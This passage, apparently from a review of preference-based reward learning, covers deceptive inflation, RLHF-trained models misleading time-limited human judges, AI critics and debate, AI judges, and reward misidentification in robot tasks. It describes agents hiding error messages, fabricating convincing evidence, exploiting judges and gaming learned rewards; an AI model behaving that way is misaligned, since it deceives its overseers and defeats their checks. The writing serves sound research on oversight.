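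If people judge by regret but the program treats their answers as being about reward, an ideal learner would score the best action in every situation 0 and any other action below 0, so maximising the score would still produce the best behaviour. Real reward models are less exact, and if one scores a promising move slightly above 0, the agent can get a higher total score by repeating that move than by finishing the task.

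In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Their preference was consistent, but the model did not capture it correctly, and the agent became trapped in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of being encouraged to explore.

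Whether preferences reflect reward or regret matters less for language models when people compare complete replies. Nothing follows the reply, and the best possible reward for a given prompt is the same for both options, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that the main method of fine-tuning language models on preferences can be derived from either assumption. Robot clips of one or two seconds usually end long before the task does, so the choice of assumption can change both the reward the program learns and which pairs it treats as too close to judge.

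## AI help where people cannot judge well

A skip button helps when two options look alike, but not when one is much worse and the judge can't tell because the work is long, technical or partly hidden. The judge may then answer quickly, confidently and wrongly. This happened with the simulated robot that held its gripper between the camera and an object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The fix was simple once the researchers had spotted the trick and knew what information the judges lacked, but in longer or more technical work, nobody may spot a similar trick.

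### Judging from partial observations

Theories of preference learning usually assume that the judge sees everything the agent does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. In their model, the judge sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but with apparent returns in place of true ones:

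apparent return = average true return of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the judge thinks it is

The reward model then learns the apparent return, even with unlimited comparisons, and training produces the policy that looks best.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the judge reads the log. The agent can install a package normally, install it with error messages switched off, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the package, the agent either skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and skipping 0. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a log with no mention of the package hides a failure, the judge will value that log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

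| Action | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 1 | 1 |
| Install with errors switched off | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skip the package | 0 | −0.6 |

Training would teach the agent to hide error messages. With these numbers, the judge would prefer the normal installation only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two-thirds.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy makes the judge overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and looks better as a result. A suspicious judge can cause the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent gives up true return to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, it might print a long, unwanted log to prove that it installed something. Their main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the judge sees. In those cases, a policy that looks best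 but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

A program that knew the judge's beliefs could correct for them. In simple simulations, this correction produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. The correction isn't always possible. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no comparison can show how much the judge would mind that.

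### Training against hurried judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model with RLHF makes people worse at judging its output. They used two models, each with seven billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The researchers got the correct answers to the questions from readers who had no time limit, and they checked each program with a full set of tests.

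The table shows how often people misjudged the models' work, and how often they accepted work that was wrong, before and after training:

| Reward used in training | All errors | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions: chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

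People approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more often correct. With the first reward, they judged the work less accurately than if they had tossed a coin. They spent as long on the trained models' work as before and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when they were wrong. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tried.

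When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the reward was at fault, not reinforcement learning. The programming result is less direct evidence about comparisons, because that reward came from a rule imitating how people test programs. The time limits were also tight, since at ordinary reading speed a person can read only about a fifth of such a passage in three minutes.

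These models are now old and small, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Training on feedback raised the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback only after the judge has seen a simulation of what happens when someone follows the advice. In the software example, the judge would find out whether the package runs, which further comparisons of the same logs could not show.

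### Critiques and evidence

Another remedy is to have an AI system point out what the judge might miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code. Training a critic raises the original problem again, because people may not be able to tell which critiques are right. To address this, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then ranked critiques of that code, knowing at least one of its bugs.

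CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT were more thorough than reviewers alone but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, and they invented fewer bugs than it did.

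The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating in only 6% of cases. The first annotators had evidently missed many mistakes. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some people may have believed a critique that described a nonexistent bug.

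McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better policies. They say the ideal test would compare a policy trained on labels from assisted people with one trained on labels from unassisted people, but that it was too expensive to run. They also warn that AI critics could replace human biases with new, consistent ones, which might make training worse. Liu and colleagues offer encouraging but indirect evidence. They got their best reward model when annotators could use search engines and AI assistants, though they didn't train a policy on it.

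In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which kind of help works. They asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies for factual accuracy. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. An AI system that searched the web and checked each claim was right 87.7% of the time.

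To measure the system's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and counted how often it gave its most common answer. On the 280 sentences where it gave that answer in 62% or fewer of the runs, the system was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending just those sentences, 15% of the total, to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which was higher than either people or the AI system achieved alone.

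The researchers then gave people different parts of the system's output. Search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where the system's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the system's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but people did significantly worse than unassisted people where it was wrong. With quotations and majority voting on the 280 sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

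As people gained practice, their unassisted accuracy rose to 82.7% and the quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than unassisted people. Help that works for beginners therefore needs retesting on the experienced annotators who would label most of the data.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had less success in *Confirmation bias*. Their participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Neither of the two studies found an overall advantage for assistance, although in the first, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong. In the second, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had made simple assistance look promising.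 They concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Debate with human judges

Debate has had better results in some recent tests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject.

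Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Weighted voting among several human judges worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges plainly learned something from the debates, but 57.6% is still a poor score on a question with two possible answers. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and the researchers say this shows the benefit carried over, but the rise was too small to rule out chance.

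An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar contrast. Judges who began with mainstream scientific views improved from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after talking to a single adviser. Giving people a single persuasive adviser seems to be a bad way to help them judge.

By contrast, showing people an argument for each verdict did not help them judge Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences. Carro and colleagues suggest one reason for such mixed results in their review of earlier work. Debate had helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly.

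### AI judges for language models

If human judgment adds little, developers can have an AI system make the comparisons, which is called AI feedback. The simulated teacher in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a reward model trained on human answers, was a version of this. More general AI judges follow written instructions, so people may only have to write the rules and check a sample of the verdicts. The number of comparisons then depends on computing power instead of human time.

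On ordinary replies, AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of replies and agreed on 78% of them. One agreed with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 75.5% of the pairs, and the other on 75%. The sample is too small to distinguish these rates. In *CriticSearch* (2025), larger models agreed with people more often about the individual steps of a search agent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest agreement, at about 80%.

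*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compares AI and human scores for how well 900 replies supported the user's control over decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, OpenAI's o3 had an agreement of 0.58 with the average human score, while individual people had only 0.32 with the average of the others. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the crowd workers, they usually sided with o3. An AI judge may thus be a better guide to average opinion than any one crowd worker, though it can't represent the people who differ from the average.

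AI judges also have biases that people may not share. Some favour longer replies, as the experiments with forum votes showed. The order of the arguments can sway others, so Carro and colleagues ran every debate in both orders. In their tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, so a method that helps people may not help an AI judge.

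Missing information affects AI judges too. *ContextRL* (2026) tested them on 30,000 answers that an automatic check had wrongly accepted, and they caught more of the errors when they had more reference material. A modest number of human explanations can also make a large set of simple choices more useful. *EnGRICH* (2026) kept the same 60,000 preference pairs but added human-written critiques for up to 12,000 of them, and the AI judge improved steadily as the number of critiques rose.

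Training a policy against a judge is a harder test of the judge's accuracy. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment they cite, debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger relative to its judge.

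### AI judges for robots

Some robotics researchers have a language model write the reward function as code. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead uses vision-language models, mostly Google's Gemini Pro, to make the preference comparisons. The program shows the model two still images and a short description of the goal. The model describes and compares the images, then picks one or reports no difference, in which case the program discards the pair.

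The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. The method used no human labels, yet on every task except the cloth, its policies were at least as good as those trained on comparisons from the task's own reward. Asking the model to choose between images worked better than asking it to score each one.

Wang and colleagues checked the model's choices against the simulator's reward, so the experiment doesn't measure agreement with people. The model chose correctly more often than not on every task, but was least reliable when the two images showed similar progress. AI judges therefore have trouble with some of the same close pairs as people. A still image also can't show how fast or how roughly the robot moved.

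For the three tasks with a robot arm, the researchers made the arm invisible in the images to focus the model on the object. This is easy in a simulator, and for real images they suggest editing the robot out. But with the arm invisible, the gripper could not block the view, so these tests can't show whether the trick that fooled OpenAI's human judges would also fool the AI judge.

ROVED, a method from Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, uses a cheap judge for most pairs and a better one, which they call the oracle, for the rest:

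1. A small vision-language network scores how well each image matches the task description. It prefers the segment with the higher total.
2. The program compares this choice with the reward model's prediction. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label.
3. If the reward model gives the choice less than a one in 1,000 chance, the program reverses the label.
4. The pairs in between are uncertain. The program sends some of them to the oracle and uses the answers to improve both the small network and the reward model.

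On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers. The reduction was 75% to 90% when the small network had already learned a related task. In the best case, ROVED needed 2,500 answers instead of 25,000, which would save about 25 hours at four seconds per answer. It still needed some oracle answers because the small network failed without them.

Ghosh and colleagues say the oracle can be a person or a large model, but they report no tests with human labellers. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED needed half as many queries as Wang and colleagues' method. The saving in people's time might be smaller than the saving in queries, because ROVED sends them the uncertain pairs. If people also find those pairs difficult, they will take longer over each answer and make more mistakes.

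### Who checks the AI judge

The case for replacing human judges with AI is strongest where AI judges are already more accurate, as they are on most of Jain and colleagues' sentences. But developers usually measure an AI judge's accuracy by how often it agrees with people, and that agreement is least informative where people are often wrong.

A perfect AI judge and one no better than people can have the same rate of agreement with human judgments. Suppose people are right on 75% of pairs. An AI judge that is always right would agree with them on 75% of pairs. So would one that is right on only 75%, if half its mistakes were on the same pairs as theirs. A judge that copied every human mistake would agree with them on 100% of pairs, more than the perfect judge would.

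Sending uncertain cases to people only partly solves this. Based on Jain and colleagues' figures, the AI system made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences where it was confident, which nobody would have checked. ROVED has the same weakness. If both of its models mistake a blocked view for a successful grasp, the pair being compared never reaches the oracle. To find such mistakes, developers would have to send people a random sample of confident cases as well.

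Researchers can, however, check judges against something more reliable than a hurried person's judgment. They can insert bugs into code, as McAleese and colleagues did, give experts unlimited time, or use tests and sensors that the judge can't see. These checks work for questions of fact but not for questions of taste, where, as Jain and colleagues point out, people's preferences define the right answer. It is therefore easier to justify letting AI judge whether a program works than letting it judge what kind of help people want.

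To settle the dispute for factual work, researchers could train policies on programming tasks with a large set of secret tests, and on simulated robot tasks with force sensors that the judges never see. Comparisons would come from four sources with equal total budgets: people alone, people with evidence, an AI judge, and an AI judge that passes uncertain pairs to people. During training, they would track how often the judges approved of the work and how often it was correct. They would need about 390 pieces of faulty work per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share that judges accepted.

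Researchers should then repeat the experiment with stronger policies and the same judges. If approval still closely matched correctness under the AI judge, replacing people would be reasonable for work of this kind. If it did so only when people had evidence or judged the uncertain pairs, human time would still be worth paying for. If approval matched correctness less closely in all four groups, more comparisons would mostly make the policies more convincing. Developers would then have to show the judges more of what happened, for example with better sensors, longer inspections or feedback after the results are known.

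## Rewards that predict choices but train bad behaviour

A reward model may predict the judges' choices well and still train a bad policy, even if the judges never make a mistake and give plenty of answers. If this problem, called reward misidentification, is common, the number and quality of the answers are not the main obstacle. The best evidence for that view comes from experiments by Tien and colleagues.

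### Failure with perfect answers

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm helps a patient, in one by feeding them with a spoon and in the other by scratching an itch on their arm. For each task, a program with access to the true reward answered 52,326 comparisons without error. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one. The last column shows how each policy scored on the learned reward.

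| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success: learned reward, true reward | Learned score: learned reward, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10%, 83% | 45, 3 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60%, 99% | 277, 124 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1%, 97% | 17, 10 |

The learned reward scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain these failures. The Reacher arm, for example, folded itself up and spun. On the recorded runs, the reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a folded arm spinning very fast above both.

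The comparisons cover every possible pair among 324 runs, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Specifying the order of the runs takes at most about 2,240 bits. That would still be enough to set about 500 weights to one part in 20, and the true reward in Reacher depends on only five inputs. The answers contained enough information, but they covered too narrow a range of behaviour.

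More data did help on one of the three tasks:

| Comparisons | Reacher success | Feeding success | Itch scratching success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| 7,140 | 5% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 10% | 60% | 1% |

More comparisons also corrected the learned reward for Half-Cheetah, the two-legged runner. With 780 comparisons, the reward scored a bad policy above a good one, but with 52,326 it ranked them correctly. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. More comparisons did not correct the rewards for Reacher or itch scratching.

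### How the feeding reward went wrong

The feeding robot's reward model learned the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. A simplified version with one direction of movement shows why the answers didn't expose the mistake:

| Position of the spoon | Signed difference | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | 5 | −5 | −5 |
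| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards give the same result for every comparison among the first three rows, which cover nearly all the recorded runs. They differ only in the last row. The real reward model had other inputs, such as the amount of food in the mouth, which may be why feeding still worked in 60% of attempts.

### Irrelevant inputs

Every input irrelevant to the task gives the reward model another way to fit the preference labels. Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs were irrelevant, including how fast the joints turned. When Tien and colleagues removed all eight, the policy improved drastically. When they removed only some, performance fell almost in line with the number that remained.

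Even a small error in how a learned reward treats an irrelevant input can train bad behaviour. In the recorded Reacher runs, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose that weight is 0.05 and recorded speeds range from 0 to 2. Speed then adds at most 0.1 to the reward, which rarely changes which run scores higher. But a policy that spins the joints at a speed of 100 gains 5 from the same weight.

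Coincidences like this become more likely as inputs are added, so high dimension makes misidentification worse even when the true reward is simple. Among 324 runs, a typical unrelated input has a correlation with the return of about 0.06, positive or negative. The largest such correlation would be about 0.10 among eight independent inputs and 0.19 among 1,000.

Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, tested larger numbers of irrelevant inputs by adding inputs of random noise to what simulated robots observe, which raised the total for Half-Cheetah from 17 to 171. Their method removes 80% of the connections from the inputs to the network. During training, it keeps deleting the weakest remaining connections and adding new ones where they would reduce the error fastest. Adding the method to three existing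 algorithms on five tasks improved the final return in all 15 cases, and by at least 50% in nearly half of them.

Results still got worse as the share of noise rose and when the noise imitated real measurements. Part of the gain came from pruning the policy's own networks, since pruning only the reward model worked significantly less well. Pruning would not have fixed the feeding reward, where the model misused a relevant input and removing the irrelevant ones didn't help.

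### Wrong answers and hidden information

Tien and colleagues also gave the simulated teacher human-like faults, such as random mistakes and a tendency to skip poor runs. The learned rewards stayed accurate on new pairs, but the policies trained on them became much worse. In one test, fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong, yet the policy seemed to do worse with 52,326 comparisons than with 7,140.

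To find out why, they measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, first on the recorded behaviour and then on the behaviour that occurred during policy training. Lower numbers are better:

| Reward model | Recorded behaviour | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Answers with random errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
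| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both comparisons, the learned reward that was closer to the true reward on the recorded behaviour was further from it after training changed the behaviour. A developer who chose the reward that better fit the recorded data would have picked the worse one each time.

Missing information hurt performance even more. In a separate feeding experiment, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food and 4% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the low success rate was due to the reward model failing to learn the task.

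Itch scratching failed for a different reason. The model had all the necessary measurements, but it had to learn to recognise a scratch from contact, movement and force. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. This supports using pretrained features, provided that pretraining supplies the right ones.

### What a low error guarantees

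Suppose one recorded run in 10,000 puts the spoon behind the head, and the reward model is completely wrong about those runs but right about all the others. Its average error is one in 10,000, which looks excellent, but a policy trained on it could still keep the spoon behind the head all the time.

Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). If the data includes every kind of behaviour, a low enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any error a developer is willing to accept, there are datasets on which a reward model can stay within that error and still rank a bad policy first. This can happen when the bad policy's behaviour makes up a smaller share of the data than the accepted error.

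High dimension makes the condition for a guarantee very hard to meet. A situation with 30 features, each present or absent, has about a billion possible combinations. Even in perfectly balanced data, each combination would make up only about a billionth of the total, so the guarantee would require an error smaller than that. Real reward models can do well with far less data because they generalise, but their accuracy on recorded pairs doesn't show whether they generalise correctly to what the policy will do.

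### Accuracy as a guide for language models

Language reward models also learn accidental rules. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* lists reply length and style as typical irrelevant factors. In a test from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), the model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In training, the other four always came from one category, such as fruit, so the rule "not a fruit" was always right. When tested on other categories, the model often did no better than the 20% expected by chance. A version that also trained on unlabelled examples from the new category learned the correct rule.

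Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how accuracy relates to policy training, using a larger reward model as the simulated teacher. One of their reward models learned only from the policy's own replies, and another only from replies in a public dataset:

| Training replies | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
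|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Public dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A benchmark built from other models' replies would rank the second model far above the first. But reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training policies, which tended to exploit the models' errors.

A reward model can rank every reply correctly but give them all nearly the same score, which provides only a weak training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in scores. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. In their experiments, a perfectly accurate model with low variance improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. In longer training, however, the gains from inaccurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

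*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. Policy performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. So a benchmark score is only a rough guide, and developers need to test the reward model with the policy they intend to train.

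### Comparing the policy's latest behaviour

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people about the policy's latest behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues recommended after their Pong agent learned to rally endlessly. Preference-Based Reward Repair uses a similar idea.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that common ways of choosing questions often select clips that don't reflect the agent's current behaviour. When they trained an agent to cross a square to a goal, most clips chosen at random or by ensemble disagreement came from places the agent no longer visited. Asking only about recent clips worked much better. On simulated walking tasks, performance declined when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history instead.

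The most detailed test on language models is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). It used four rounds of training, with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model served as the simulated teacher. After one round, optimising the policy too far made its true score collapse below zero. After four, the score stayed positive even when the reward model was trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts, so some of the benefit came from fresh data and not just from more of it. Pooling the data from all four rounds worked best. Gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained.

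Tien and colleagues had less success. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original runs, and updated the reward and policy. The reward model continued to predict choices well, but the policy remained poor, possibly because they kept training the same one. Wolf and colleagues found that policies rarely recovered from severe overoptimisation, and that restarting from the original weights in each round was more reliable.

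The number of rounds needed may also grow with the number of possible mistakes. If each round exposes one irrelevant input that the policy has learned to exploit, a reward with 200 such inputs could need 200 rounds. Four rounds helped a small language model, but that doesn't show how many a larger problem would need.

### Pessimism and limits on divergence

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust them only where they agree. Suppose a spoon behind the head gets scores of 9, 8 and −5 from three models. The average is 4, so a policy trained on the average may still learn to put the spoon there. A pessimistic method uses the lowest score, −5, so the policy learns to avoid that position.

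This fails if all the models make the same mistake. Models trained on the same feeding runs would probably all learn something like the signed difference, because it fits those runs so well. Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from different rounds, which had at least learned from different replies. Averaging them was no better than using the latest model alone. Using the lowest score worked much better with 160-million-parameter reward models than with 70-million-parameter ones, and came close to the results from pooling all the data. Experiments on small language models therefore support pessimism, as does Zhu and colleagues' proof for linear rewards.

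A divergence budget is meant to keep the policy near behaviour the reward model has learned about. How well this works depends on how rare the bad behaviour is and how small the budget is. Suppose the starting policy makes a mistake in one reply out of 10,000, and the reward model scores that mistake highly. A budget of 1 allows the policy to make it in about 15% of replies, and a budget of 5 in more than 60%. A budget small enough to prevent this would also prevent most improvements.

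Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for moving away from the recorded behaviour, using a network to estimate how far it had moved. Performance got even worse, because the policy exploited that network's errors as well. Robots that learn from scratch also start with random movements, so their behaviour has to change a great deal. Divergence limits make more sense for a language model that already writes reasonable replies.

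### When only recorded behaviour is available

Running the latest policy to get new clips is sometimes unsafe or expensive. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks for this situation. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The agent stops at the goal, so still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

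Their method chooses runs by information gain and sorts them into a complete ranking. Sorting 100 runs takes at least 525 correct answers and determines the order of all 4,950 pairs. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning and 13.3 for information gain without the ranking. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the statistical evidence is modest. Standard active querying was often no better than ordinary preference learning. A complete ranking can't solve the problem by itself, since Tien's 52,326 comparisons already ranked all 324 runs, and the choice of which runs to rank matters more.

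*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's feature space. Training then makes the reward model predict the choice from the features along that direction, and discourages it from using other features.

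In their main test, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. When the researchers swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained with reasons for the answers. With camera images, the ordinary model was right only 17% of the time, so it had clearly learned to choose by colour. Increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped methods that did not use reasons this way, while the new method reached 91%. With the original 1,000 comparisons, giving reasons for only a quarter of the answers still led to 78% accuracy.

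These results are strong, but a program wrote all the reasons, and in the cube tests every reason named the correct feature. People may give reasons that are vague or mistaken, or that don't specify how the reward should continue beyond the recorded behaviour. For example, someone judging the feeding robot would probably say "the spoon got closer to the mouth". That reason fits both the correct reward and the signed difference until somebody sees a spoon go past the mouth.

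## Comparisons combined with other sources of reward

People can often write a partly correct reward by hand, although the usual case for learning from comparisons assumes they can't. OpenAI's researchers wrote a working backflip reward in two hours. But people struggle to find and fix the parts of a reward that are wrong. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they design rewards by trial and error and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Comparisons might therefore only have to supply what a formula, a demonstration or an automatic check leaves out.

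### Demonstrations first

DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, uses a demonstration to decide which rewards are plausible before it asks anything. Each candidate reward gets a starting weight:

starting weight ∝ exp(β × return the candidate gives the demonstration)

The constant β sets how much the demonstrator is trusted. If one candidate scores the demonstration 10 points higher than another, the higher-scoring candidate starts out 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.2, but only 1.2 times as likely when β is 0.02. Comparisons then update these weights as usual.

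In simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30, 35 and 20 comparisons alone, respectively. The demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. These rewards had only three or four features, so a demonstration could not have saved many comparisons.

Three demonstrations worked better than one in the landing task and early in the driving task, but worse in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to give. Several clumsy demonstrations can lead the program to assign high probability to the wrong rewards, which the comparisons then have to correct.

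Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. They preferred the robot trained with one demonstration and 15 comparisons to the one trained with five demonstrations. The second robot often didn't reach for the target because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. But people did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each new question.

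Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, developed DemPref further and proved that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but the program can aim its questions better once it has seen one. In simulations the order made only a small difference. Their program stops asking when the burden of even the best remaining question would outweigh its expected information, and they prove that this is the right time to stop. They leave open how many demonstrations to collect.

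Neither version uses a neural reward model, but demonstrations can also help train agents that do. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons in nine Atari games, and their agents beat pure imitation in seven.

### Repairing a hand-written formula

Preference-Based Reward Repair, from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, starts with a designer's formula and a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human examples. It then repeats four steps:

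1. Train a policy on the formula plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a judge to compare runs from one policy with runs from the other.
4. Fit the correction again, using all the answers so far.

The last step minimises

loss = ordinary preference loss + λ₁ × (corrections to pairs the formula ranks correctly)² + λ₂ × (corrections to the preferred run in pairs it ranks wrongly)²

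The λ₁ term keeps the formula's rewards unchanged where they already agree with the judge. Where they disagree, the program could raise the preferred run's reward or lower the other run's. The λ₂ term makes it lower the other run's reward, which suits formulas that overrate some kind of bad behaviour.

Suppose a delivery robot can take four routes:

| Route | Formula's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
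| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C, the reference | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 |

The first policy takes route A. The judge prefers C to A, so the program lowers A's score below 5. The next policy takes B, the best route, so the program has found it with one comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in a case like this with n options, comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average, or 500 for 1,000 routes.

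In the same example, the method would fail if D were really worth 12. The judge would still prefer B to C, and the formula would already rank them that way, so the program would correct nothing and no policy would ever try D. The full algorithm can explore further in such cases, but the researchers turned that part off in their experiments because the calculation it needs is intractable for complex rewards.

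They tested it on four tasks with faulty formulas:

| Task | Fault in the formula | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | 361 |
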